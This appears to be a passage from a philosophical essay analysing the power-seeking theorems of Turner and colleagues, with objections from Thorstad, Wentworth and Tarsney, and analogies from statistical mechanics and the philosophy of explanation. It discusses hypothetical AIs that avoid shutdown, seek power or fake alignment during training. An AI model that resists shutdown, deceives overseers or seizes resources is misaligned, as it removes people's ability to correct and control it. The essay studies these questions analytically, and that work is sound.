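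Wentworth illustrated the difference with a real-time strategy game, in which players gather resources and use them to build armies. Given enough time, a player can create or destroy almost any unit or building, but building each one requires resources. The later state of the game therefore depends mainly on a few resource totals, and players with different long-term goals will compete for the same resources. More generally, an agent can control many things nearby, but only a few of them make much difference to things far away. Agents with distant aims will therefore all try to control those few. Wentworth regarded the fact that so few things have distant effects as the main feature that determines whether instrumental convergence occurs in a given world, and pointed out that this feature can be described without mentioning agents.

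This comes closer than a count of endpoints to explaining why money or energy is useful. It also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue as circumstances change, since the factory will need electricity whatever it makes. Turner agreed with the criticism and acknowledged that applying the theorems requires certain summary facts about the environment, which people may not have for the environments they care about. Turner added that agents with distant aims will compete for the important variables only if they care about something that depends on those variables, so an agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to compete. Wentworth's review set out an idea for a theory without proving a theorem, but it suggested how to say which goals lead to which kinds of control.

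### Decision-makers that don't choose the best action

An explanation that holds for many goals would be more useful if it also held for AIs that make mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It covers any decision-maker with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. A decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some relabelling of the setting turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second.

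They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. An agent that picks the ending with the highest score behaves like the AI in the table above, so four of the six versions of its goal lead it to survive. An agent that chooses an ending at random survives with probability 2/3, whatever its setting. A third agent has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only if the setting is 1. All three are retargetable from dying to surviving. An agent that always chooses death isn't, because changing its setting never makes it survive.

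The earlier paper left open whether having more ways to relabel a goal guarantees a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli show that it does if no two of those ways produce the same goal. In the table, swapping S and A produces two right-favouring goals, and swapping S and B produces two different ones. Two such swaps guarantee that at least twice as many goals favour right as left, and $n$ guarantee at least $n$ times as many.

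These results make the tendency look more robust, but they also show that it can have different explanations. The agent that chooses at random survives more often than not because two of the three endings involve surviving, not because survival serves its goal. Knowing that an AI is retargetable therefore doesn't settle whether it took an action for the sake of its goal.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training by treating the reward function as a setting of the training process. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, however engineers change the rewards for items. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword several rooms away. If it produces an agent that stays in the first room to collect the key there, swapping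 the rewards for the key and the sword will produce one that leaves. The map is the same for both algorithms, but it can explain an agent's behaviour only if training allows the agent to discover what the map contains. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, so sufficiently capable agents will seek power under most settings of the reward.

The result also depends on whether one relabels moves or outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its settings score moves, most settings favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If they score long-term outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because nearly all the outcomes come after that move. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are retargetable over outcomes both more worrying and more useful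 in practice. But the layout of the game's temple doesn't determine whether a given agent's goal concerns moves or outcomes.

### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on the dependence on counting. In the example, an agent can initially shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is best for most goals.

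The same thing happens at the original fork if we replace S with five permanent states, in each of which the AI counts sheep in a different way, and leave A, B and the roads to them unchanged. There are now seven outcomes an AI might want, five of them on the left. With equal weights, the probability of going left rises from 1/3 to 5/7, or about 71%.

Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive responses. If they accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, then the danger they identified can easily be solved by providing a Dreamland and telling AIs about it. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike, then counting states doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. In that case, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

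A defender could take the first option and deny that the solution would work on real systems. An AI trained to run a factory is unlikely to have strong preferences between ways of counting sheep, so it would have no reason to enter Dreamland. This is plausible, and it would mean that the danger remains. But it also concedes that the goals of real AIs aren't spread evenly over states, so the count is no longer a good guide to those goals.

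It would be better to permute only the differences that an AI could care about. If it values the five sheep-counting states alike, they count as one outcome, and going right is again favoured by two to one. Turner and Tadepalli's definitions allow for this, because they require each relabelled setting to be one the decision-maker could have. In one of their versions of Montezuma's Revenge, the reward depends only on which items the player holds, so adding a thousand screens that show the same items would not add any new goals. But somebody has to decide which differences matter to the AI. If it doesn't care about the difference between A and B either, neither direction is favoured. Turner raised a related problem in 2021. Engineers often build reward functions out of a few features of the environment, and many permutations of such a function might be impossible to express with those features.

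Wentworth's proposal suggests another reply. An AI inside Dreamland can't affect anything outside it, however many states Dreamland has. An AI that wants something to happen in the outside world therefore has no use for Dreamland, but it still has a use for energy and computers. This reply doesn't depend on counting states or on anyone's uncertainty. It does assume that the AI's goal concerns the outside world, because an AI whose goal could be fully achieved inside Dreamland would have good reason to go there. The environment therefore explains the AI's behaviour only when combined with the kind of goal the AI has.

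### Turner's change of mind

Turner no longer supports much of what the theorems originally seemed to show about AI. In 2023, Turner added a warning to the 2019 account of the early results, calling their narrow technical claims correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. In 2024, Turner also stopped endorsing the 2021 account of the permutation argument because its speculation seemed wrong, though Turner still considered its technical explanations correct.

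One of the speculations was about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Turner had suggested that a counting argument might explain why this is common: an AI with the wrong goal could have many reasons to hide it but few to reveal it. Turner now says that deceptive alignment isn't known to be common. The argument may therefore have no pattern to explain.

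Turner mainly objects to treating a reward function as a specification of the AI's goal, because rewards in training only strengthen some of the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour. Permuting a reward function changes the training signal, but how this changes the AI's goal is a separate question. The permutation argument still shows which actions would be best under most reward functions, but many of those functions may not match the goal of any system that training would produce.

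Turner considers the 2022 paper more realistic on this point because it treats the reward function as an input to training. Turner and Tadepalli do speculate in it that different rewards would give an AI different internal goals, much as changing a person's sense of pleasure would presumably change what they care about.

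## The view that only the AI's own goal explains what it does

Turner's later doubts about reward functions suggest a simpler way to explain an AI's behaviour. If training produced an AI that wants A, and A lies to the right, then the AI went right because it wanted A. The goals it might have had instead seem irrelevant, and so do anyone's credences about them. One can set out this objection in five steps:

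1. What an AI chooses depends on its goal, its beliefs about the world and the options open to it.
2. An outside observer's credence about the AI's goal is none of these.
3. So if the credence changes while the goal, beliefs and options stay the same, the AI makes the same choice.
4. A fact explains a choice only if the choice depends on it.
5. So the observer's credence doesn't explain the choice.

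The mathematics supports the first three steps. Turner and colleagues write the set of optimal policies in a given environment as $\Pi^*(R,\gamma)$, which depends on the reward function and the discount rate. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ appears only afterwards, in the definition of optimality probability. Replacing $\mathcal{D}$ with another distribution changes that probability but not any agent's optimal policies.

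Step 1 mentions beliefs because the AI's own ignorance can change what it does. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has to learn its environment by trial and error. Going left leads to two final outcomes, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, so in practice the agent will never discover them. Suppose the rewards of the five outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that knows how to reach all five then goes right with probability 3/5, whereas one that knows only the three easy outcomes goes left with probability 2/3. If an observer didn't know about the two hard outcomes, their forecast would change but the agent's choice would not.

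Step 1 includes beliefs and options as well as the goal, so the steps don't establish that the goal is the whole explanation. For example, an AI that wants A goes right because it wants A and because A is on the right. The view that only the AI's own goal explains its behaviour is therefore best understood as excluding observers' credences and the goals the AI doesn't have from the explanation.

### Goals the AI doesn't have

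Thorstad argues for leaving out the other goals with an example based on Turner and colleagues' two rooms, with shutdown as a third option. The agent values the eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). It shuts down because that gives it 3 at every step, while either room gives it at most 2. The other rows of the table show two permutations of its values.

| | Shutdown | Start | Left entrance | Left room | Right entrance | Right room | What the agent does |
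|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | shuts down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | goes right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | goes left |

There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best outcome in 321 of them, or about 19%. But Thorstad writes that this agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution is a permutation that only swaps pairs). The permutations are "motivationally inert", so the 19% is no evidence of what this agent will do.

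Thorstad then suggests that the count is most naturally read as a claim about luck. The agent wants to shut down, but it could easily have had one of the other sets of values, most of which favour staying on. If its designers had built it slightly differently, or trained it in a slightly different environment, it might have resisted shutdown. Anyone who trains many such agents should therefore expect many of them to resist.

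Thorstad doubts that the other sets of values could so easily have come about, and gives a human comparison. Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would regard robbery as mildly good and helping as terrible. Some people may have had such values, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have been one of them. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime. Yet adding crimes to the list doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

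The comparison is convincing in Thorstad's case because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. The question is whether training makes terrible goals similarly unlikely in an AI. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that AI systems can understand such things, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

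This is weak evidence about goals, since a system can describe the right thing to do without being motivated to do it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and accepts that someone could argue that superintelligent agents will have the first without the second. Thorstad objects that people assume this without argument.

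Training does sometimes produce a goal close to a permutation of the intended one. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and the agent came to value the keys as well. When it had plenty of keys available, it collected them and ignored the chests. Some of the value the designers had meant for opening chests had gone to collecting keys. Counting within an orbit treats this kind of swap the same as swapping the values of curing patients and giving them tumours, even though it is much harder to imagine training doing that by accident.

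Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They say that, in the environments their theorems cover, someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. But they acknowledge that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad replies that this difficulty also needs an argument. If we assume nothing about the designers, the most we can conclude from the theorems is that designers should use some judgement.

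### A state with more POWER that most agents avoid

Another way to test whether averages over goals explain an AI's behaviour is to find a case where the average favours one action but most goals favour another. Turner and colleagues' detour example is such a case, because the northern state has more POWER but most goals favour going north-east. They included it to correct the suspicion that optimal policies seek POWER by definition.

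A simple map shows how this can happen. In the northern state, the agent can either stay forever (outcome C) or move on to the north-eastern state, where it can settle in A or B. The rewards for the three outcomes are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the agent is extremely patient. The best reward it can reach averages 3/4 from the north, where all three outcomes are available, and 2/3 from the north-east, where only A and B are. But each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. An agent that prefers C goes north, while one that prefers A or B goes straight to the north-east, because going north first would mean spending a step in a state it likes less.

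The northern state's extra POWER of 1/12 comes entirely from the one-third of goals that rank C first. For agents with those goals, being able to stay in the north is worth an extra 1/4 per step on average. For agents with other goals, it is worth nothing, and going north would be a detour. Turner and colleagues loosely describe this as a contrast between the mean and the median. POWER depends on how well agents do on average, so a large gain for a minority can outweigh a small loss for the majority.

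The agents that go north do so because of C, so "It went north because the north has more POWER" is the wrong explanation of any optimal agent's choice here. The same is true at the original fork, where most AIs go to the state with more POWER, but each goes there for the one outcome it wants. An agent that was unsure of its own goal and expected to learn it later could have a reason to care about the average, but the agents in this model know their goals.

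The example is less damaging to optimality probability, which would lead an observer to expect the agent to go north-east, as most agents do. But optimality probability also summarises many goals, and an agent that goes north-east to reach A would do so even if every other possible goal favoured going north. Optimality probability can therefore predict the agent's behaviour well without being one of the agent's reasons for it.

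### Milk, coffee and spatulas

The objection resembles Albert's complaint about the physics of melting ice, which Albert also applies to milk mixing into coffee. Albert finds it insane to suppose that our ignorance of the molecules helps to mix the milk. Albert argues that probabilities can't explain the mixing unless they have something to do with how things turn out, and that if they do, our ignorance of how the molecules are arranged can't determine what the probabilities are.

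Albert also shows that equal weights can fail badly. If a spatula were equally likely to be anywhere in an apartment, then across all the apartments on earth that contain one, the ratio of spatulas in bathtubs to spatulas in kitchen drawers would equal the ratio of the two volumes. But spatulas are hardly ever in bathtubs. Albert therefore applies equal weights only when we describe a system by properties such as its temperature and pressure, so the rule no longer covers spatulas. An AI's goal seems more like the location of a spatula than the arrangement of molecules, because a developer has been trying to put a particular goal into the AI, much as people put spatulas in drawers, though developers do so less reliably.

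Some defenders of the physicists' explanation accept that the probabilities are the credences a rational person with limited information ought to have. Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, discusses two replies they could make to Albert. One is that the explanation does include facts about the world, because the laws and the state of the cup determine which credence is right. Meacham answers that we can put all those facts into the question and ask why the milk mixed, given these laws and a cup into which someone had just poured milk. The defenders can then answer only with a claim about what somebody ought to believe.

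The other reply is that the probabilities were never meant to explain anything. On this view, only the molecules' exact starting positions and speeds, together with the laws of motion, explain why the milk mixed. This closely resembles the view that only the AI's own goal explains what it does, and Meacham thinks it has serious drawbacks. It implies that people are mistaken when they feel they understand something new after learning that nearly every arrangement leads to mixing. Other sciences would lose explanations too. For example, photosynthesis depends on processes that are extremely probable but not certain according to statistical mechanics, so the standard account of why it happens in sunlight would no longer count as an explanation.

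Similarly, anyone who takes the strict view of AI has to accept that the behaviour of the thousand AIs at the fork has a thousand separate explanations, and that the layout adds nothing to them. This is easier to accept than in physics, because the pattern at the fork is much weaker, but it would be harder to accept in an environment where nearly every goal led an AI to take the same path.

Albert avoids the dilemma by treating the probabilities as objective, but it is hard to exclude the observer completely. Huggett noticed that Albert later says the equally likely arrangements are those compatible with the "information we happen to have". What we happen to know can't explain why ice melts any better than our ignorance can, so Huggett assumes that this was a slip, but finds it hard to say what the rule should be instead. In *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2008) raises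 two objections to a version of the objective reading and concludes that the only way to overcome them is to treat the probabilities as epistemic, meaning that they concern what people know or believe.

### Two true statistics about one patient

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it "was to be expected" given certain facts. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, quotes this principle to reject it. Hempel's principle would make an explanation very similar to a good forecast, blurring the distinction between the two that the objection relies on.

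Hempel himself found a difficulty with applying the principle to statistics. *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* (Hempel, 1968) gives the example of a patient who has a malaria infection but also a protective trait. An infected person has a 90% chance of developing the disease, while someone with the trait has a 95% chance of not developing it. Both statistics are true and apply to the patient, so one of them will make the outcome look expected whether the patient falls ill or stays well.

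The same problem can arise at the fork. Suppose two-thirds of all the AIs that reach it go right, but 90% of those from one laboratory go left. An AI from that laboratory belongs to both groups. Whichever way it goes, one of these true statistics seems to explain its choice.

Hempel responded by making statistical explanation relative to a state of knowledge. The explanation must use the most specific group that the available information shows to be relevant, so a doctor who knows about the protective trait can't explain an illness with the 90% figure. Coffa (1974) argued in *Hempel's ambiguity* that nobody should accept this. When we explain something with strict laws, we can distinguish a true explanation from one that our evidence merely supports, and what the evidence supports is that the explanation is true. Hempel's statistical explanations exist only relative to what someone knows,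 so they have no truth of this kind for the evidence to support.

This would be awkward for anyone investigating an AI. An outsider and a developer with different information could explain the same turn differently, and neither would be wrong. If the outsider then read the developer's files, the explanation of yesterday's turn would change, although the turn itself had not. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, agreed that Coffa had found a crucial point, and imagined a being that knows every law and all the relevant starting conditions. It would not need statistical explanations, because it could deduce everything that happens. Similarly, someone who knows the AI's goal and the map can replace the probability of 2/3 with 0 or 1.

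A defender of Hempel can reply that denying that explanation is relative to knowledge doesn't remove the original problem, since we still need a way to choose between the two statistics. Railton (1978) offered one that doesn't mention anyone's knowledge. On his account, we explain a chance event by describing the chance mechanism that produced it, whether or not anyone should have expected the event. This works only if the probabilities measure objective chances.

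The AI at the fork takes the road to the outcome it wants, so its choice involves no such chance. Chance may have affected which outcome it came to want, since engineers usually start training from random numbers. (Most computers produce these by a fixed rule, so they might not meet Railton's standard.) Suppose that repeating the same training many times produced an AI that wanted A or B in two-thirds of the runs. That figure would describe the training process and could help explain how this AI got its goal. An outsider who reached 2/3 by treating three possible goals as equally likely would match that figure only by coincidence.

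### Forecasts and robust explanations

The five steps show that an observer's credence isn't a cause of the AI's choice, but this is no objection to forecasting. Someone can give "right" a probability of 2/3 without thinking that the number affects the AI. Thorstad's doubts about permutations do matter to forecasters, because they give a reason not to weight all the permuted goals equally.

Robust explanations, which show that many different goals would have led to the same choice, are also consistent with the five steps. They rely on the layout of the environment, which determines the options in step 1. They also meet the condition in step 4, because an AI that wants A or B would have gone left if both outcomes had been on the left. Someone who accepts all five steps can therefore still accept that the layout explains why AIs with different goals so often make the same turn.

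But Thorstad's argument does limit which goals such an explanation can include. Whether an AI would have gone right with most of the goals it might have had depends on which goals those were. If training could have produced only an AI that wants S or one that wants A, one of the two possible goals leads right. Adding B, which the AI could never have wanted, raises the share to two in three and makes the explanation look more robust than it is. A similar mistake would inflate the count in Thorstad's Dreamland if the AI could never have cared which way it counted sheep.

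### Whether a trained model has a goal

So far, the objection has assumed that there is a fact about what the AI wants. This is true in the mathematical models, because the modeller writes down a reward function and the agent maximises it. Nobody writes a goal into a trained neural network in this way. Thorstad notes that many arguments about what AIs will pursue assume that AIs have goals and optimise them, and that this may not be obvious.

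In the 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes two senses in which a system might optimise a function. External optimisation concerns the function developers reward the system for during training, such as the time users spend on a website. Internal optimisation concerns any function the system itself learns to optimise when it produces its responses. Thorstad reports that some researchers doubt that artificial agents will learn to optimise any function internally. Even among those who expect this, it is widely thought that sophisticated agents will do so through a rich set of processes far more complicated than the simple learning tasks used to train them.

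The agent with the keys shows why this is difficult to settle by watching behaviour. In environments where a key was mainly useful for opening a chest, an agent that valued only chests would have acted much like one that also valued keys. When keys became plentiful, the agent's behaviour changed. This could be because it had valued keys all along, or because it had learned a habit of going towards keys without ranking them against chests. The network would have determined what the agent did in either case, but a goal would be part of the explanation only in the first.

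If a network represents outcomes and steers towards some of them, the objection holds as stated. An investigator could in principle find the part that does this, alter it and see whether the choice changes. If the network contains only many habits that suited its training, then "its goal" is an observer's summary of how it behaves. Explaining an AI's right turns by its desire to go right is circular if the desire was inferred from those turns.

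The argument against credences still works if the AI has no goal. An outsider's credence isn't part of whatever inside the network produces a right turn, so one can replace "goal" in step 1 with "internal workings" without affecting the rest of the argument. But the claim that the AI's own goal explains its behaviour would then be false, because the explanation would be its habits and how training produced them.

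A system might also have something between a single fixed goal and no goal. It might steer towards A after one instruction and towards B after another, with no further goal that accounts for both. Permuted goals would then be less clearly inert, because two versions of the same goal would each influence the system in different circumstances. "It wants A with probability one half" might correctly describe how the system behaves across the instructions it receives, rather than express doubt about one hidden fact.

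Forecasters face this problem too. A goal distribution assigns probabilities to complete reward functions, so it can't represent a system that lacks one. A system with strong habits but no consistent ranking of outcomes isn't indifferent, and no point in Tarsney's cube represents it. Even a system with a definite goal may fail to act on it, since trained systems rarely act optimally. An AI that wants A might go left by mistake, and its goal alone wouldn't explain why.

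## Why developers and outsiders rank the same situations differently

Suppose the AI at the fork wants exactly one of three outcomes and always takes the turn that leads to it. As before, left leads to permanent shutdown (S) and right leads to a choice between A and B. The outsider has a credence of 1/3 in each goal. The developer has spent months training the AI to shut down at forks like this one but knows that training sometimes goes wrong, so the developer's credences are 0.90 in S and 0.05 in each of A and B.

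The AI's goal is all-or-nothing, so the left-hand state's POWER equals the observer's credence in S, and the right-hand state's POWER equals the observer's combined credence in A and B.

| Observer | Credence in S | Credence in A | Credence in B | POWER of left | POWER of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The developer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
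| Someone certain that the AI wants S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone certain that the AI wants B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The developer and the outsider rank the two states in opposite order, despite looking at the same AI. The last column is also the probability each observer gives to the AI going right.

The outsider and the developer disagree only about how likely each goal is. They agree about the map and about what an AI with each goal would do, so studying the map more closely wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

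The order can also flip when goals aren't all-or-nothing. Suppose both observers think the rewards of A and B are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The outsider thinks the same of S, so for the outsider the left has POWER 1/2 and the right has POWER 2/3. The developer knows that S has a reward of 0.7, so for the developer the left has more POWER. But the better of A and B is worth more than 0.7 with probability $1-0.7^2=0.51$, so the developer still thinks the AI is slightly more likely to go right.

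The disagreement affects decisions. In the earlier example, where a guard costs 10 and prevents 30 units of damage, the outsider at the original fork pays for the guard. The developer doesn't, because they expect only 3 units of damage. Both would pay if the damage were more than 100 units.

Whether the developer or the outsider forecasts better depends on how reliable the training is. If 900 of a thousand such AIs want S, the developer's forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.09, far better than the outsider's 0.41. If only 500 want S, the developer scores 0.41 and the outsider 0.28. The developer does better only if more than about 62% of the AIs want S. So knowing what the training was for helps only someone who also knows roughly how often it works.

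### What relabelling leaves out

The orbit of the developer's belief contains three versions, which assign the 0.90 credence to S, A and B respectively. The probability of going right is 0.10 in the first version, which is the developer's actual belief, and 0.95 in the other two. Most versions therefore favour going right, as the theorem requires, but the actual belief doesn't.

Averaging the three versions gives each goal a credence of $(0.90+0.05+0.05)/3=1/3$, which is what the outsider believes. Relabelling keeps the information that the AI probably wants one particular outcome, but discards the information about which one, which the developer needs to predict the turn.

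Rohin Shah, a co-author of the theorems, illustrated this problem with a shopper who can go to a small shop that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. For every goal that makes the small shop the better choice, swapping the goods produces a goal that makes the supermarket better. Someone who knows nothing about the shopper, and thinks each of the six kinds of goods is equally likely to be the one wanted, should expect a trip to the supermarket with probability 2/3. But a friend who knows that the shopper likes books and doesn't care much about food can accept that the shopper might want food and still think it very unlikely. Shah thought that nobody could rule out a similar imbalance in the goals that people actually give to AI systems.

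Even observers who are content to count relabelled goals can't always combine the results into one ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that two comparisons may hold under different versions of a belief. Suppose that one road leads to a single permanent outcome, a second to a choice of two others, and a third to a choice of three more. An AI's goal gives the six outcomes six different scores, and the POWER of each road under that goal is the best score it leads to. The second road beats the first under 2/3 of the versions of the goal, and the third beats the second under 3/5. Each comparison holds under most versions, but the full ranking of third, second, first holds under only 1/3 of them.

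### An observer who knows the goal

An observer who knows the AI's goal doesn't need to average over other goals, so POWER becomes the AI's own valuation of what it can get after reaching a state. An optimal AI choosing between next states that it can reach for certain picks the one with the highest $R(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{POWER}(s)$. If the discount rate is 0.99, POWER counts 99 times as much as the immediate reward. To this observer, "this patient AI seeks POWER" therefore means little more than "this AI goes where it can get what it wants", which is also true of an AI that wants to shut down and does so.

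Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the highest reward that any state offers, averaged over the goal distribution. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there, which is close to being able to do anything. But if the goal is known to be S, permanent shutdown also reaches the limit.

This is far from the everyday meaning of power. A prisoner who wants nothing except to stay in the cell has everything they want, but nobody would call them powerful. Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, including goals the person doesn't have, and a distribution concentrated on one goal leaves those out. The developer's figure of 0.90 for the left-hand state has the same defect to a lesser degree, because it measures how well the developer expects the AI to do after shutting down and hardly reflects how many different things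 the AI could do.

Tarsney quotes a related complaint from Gallow. If power means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without sacrifice, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. A measure of power can avoid this only by including goals that the AI may not have, and somebody has to decide how to weight them.

### Disagreement between ignorant observers

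The developer disagrees with the outsider because the developer knows something about which outcome the AI wants. But two observers can also disagree when neither knows anything about the AI's preferences. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two ways of influencing a lottery (a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes).

With three outcomes, one option lets the AI remove any one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The other option lets it boost any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the other two at 0.

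| Agent | Expected utility of removing an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (values of 1, 1 and 0) | 1 | 4/5 | removes the bad outcome |
| Hard to please (values of 1, 0 and 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 | boosts the good outcome |

The easily pleased agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and removing that outcome protects it completely. The hard-to-please agent wants the one good outcome, and removing a bad outcome raises the probability of the good one less than boosting the good one does.

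Most agents are somewhere between the two. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$, then removing the worst has an expected utility of $(1+m)/2$ and boosting the best has one of $(3+m)/5$. Removing is better if $m$ is above 1/3. An observer who thinks the three values are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range should give a 2/3 probability to the AI removing an outcome, because $m$ is then uniform between 0 and 1. An observer who instead expects AIs to care intensely about one thing and little about anything else will expect $m$ to be small and the AI to boost an outcome.

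Both observers can treat the three outcomes exactly alike. They can also satisfy Tarsney's other conditions for ignorance by giving every region of possible goals some probability, however small. Tarsney shows that probability distributions meeting all the conditions can make either choice almost certain. The two observers differ in their beliefs about the shape of the AI's goal, meaning how its values are spread between the best outcome and the worst.

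Swapping labels doesn't help here, because it never changes which choice an agent's goal favours. An easily pleased agent removes an outcome no matter which of the three it dislikes, while every version of the hard-to-please agent's goal favours boosting. Counting within orbits therefore shows all the goals in an orbit favouring the same choice, but that choice is removing for one agent and boosting for the other.

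Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations can predict what an agent with a random goal will probably choose, unless the observer assumes more about the goals. One natural candidate ranks situations by the highest probability the agent could give to each possible event, averaged over all events. With three outcomes there are eight events, counting the event that no outcome occurs and the event that some outcome occurs. The average is about 0.69 for removing and 0.65 for boosting, so removing confers more power by this measure. Yet hard-to-please agents would all choose to boost.

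Tarsney thinks that a definition of power that ignores how agents come by their goals either can't compare some situations or makes comparisons that fail to predict what agents do. POWER can compare any two situations, because it gives every state a number once a goal distribution is chosen. But an observer who expects AIs to be easily pleased will choose a different distribution from one who expects them to be hard to please.

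### Orderings that don't depend on anyone's credences

All observers rank some pairs of situations the same way. Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries an agent can bring about in them, including those it can produce by choosing at random. Under the ordering Tarsney calls inclusion, one situation confers more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and at least one more.

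The developer and the outsider can rank the two sides of the original fork differently because each side offers something the other lacks. S is available only on the left, and A and B only on the right. Suppose somebody builds a road from the right-hand junction to S. The right now offers everything the left does, so its POWER is 1 for every observer, while the left has POWER 0.90 for the developer and 0.33 for the outsider. If an AI that wants S tosses a coin to choose between the two roads to it, the developer expects the AI to go right with probability 0.55 and the outsider with probability 0.83, so both rank the right above the left. An observer who knows that the AI wants S gives both sides POWER 1, which makes them equal but doesn't reverse the order.

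Tarsney's second ordering, interiority, is more demanding. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent must be able to shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction and still have a lottery in the larger set. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can then always do better by moving probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it will choose the larger set with probability 1, whatever its goal.

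Removing and boosting are an example. Suppose that without either, the AI faces a fixed lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. An AI that can remove an outcome, and can also randomise, can produce any lottery in which no outcome has a probability above 1/2. An AI that can boost can produce any lottery in which every outcome has a probability of at least 1/5. Each of these sets surrounds the even lottery, so every observer should expect the AI to give up the even lottery for either kind of control. But neither set contains the other, so observers can disagree about which kind the AI would prefer.

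Observers who agree about direction can still disagree about how much the AI would risk. Suppose that trying to gain the ability to boost might bring about the AI's worst outcome instead. The hard-to-please agent gets 1/3 from the even lottery and 3/5 from boosting, so it would accept a risk of up to 44%. The easily pleased agent gets 2/3 and 4/5, so it would accept up to 17%. An observer worried that an AI will make a dangerous attempt to gain control therefore still needs to know something about its goal.

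Tarsney argues that these orderings cover some of the standard examples of instrumental convergence. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then the lotteries available to it if it survives include the one available if it is destroyed. Gaining information never takes a lottery away, since the agent can ignore what it has learned. All-purpose resources such as money and energy might expand an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney calls this a considerable idealisation.

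The argument about survival depends on whether being shut down counts as the same outcome as standing still with the power on. An AI that wants to be switched off doesn't get what it wants by standing still, so for that AI shutdown is an outcome that survival doesn't offer, and inclusion fails as it does at the original fork. An observer who thinks an AI couldn't care about the difference will treat the two as the same outcome and rank survival higher. That ranking therefore still depends on a belief about the AI's possible goals.

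Tarsney also says that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that inclusion or interiority can rank. Nearly every choice closes off something another would have left open. A company that spends its money on computers can't spend it on lawyers, and seeking high office makes a quiet private life hard to get back.

To cover more cases, Tarsney adds versions of both orderings that allow outcomes to be relabelled. At the original fork, right ranks above left on permuted inclusion, because swapping S with A turns what is available on the left into part of what is available on the right. But these versions work only for observers who treat the outcomes alike, and the developer doesn't. Even for observers who do, the direction that ranks higher on permuted inclusion isn't always more likely to be chosen. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a single lottery, with probabilities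 of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, one with the first two probabilities swapped and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Down has more options, but an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference, so an observer who treats the outcomes alike should expect each direction with probability 1/2.

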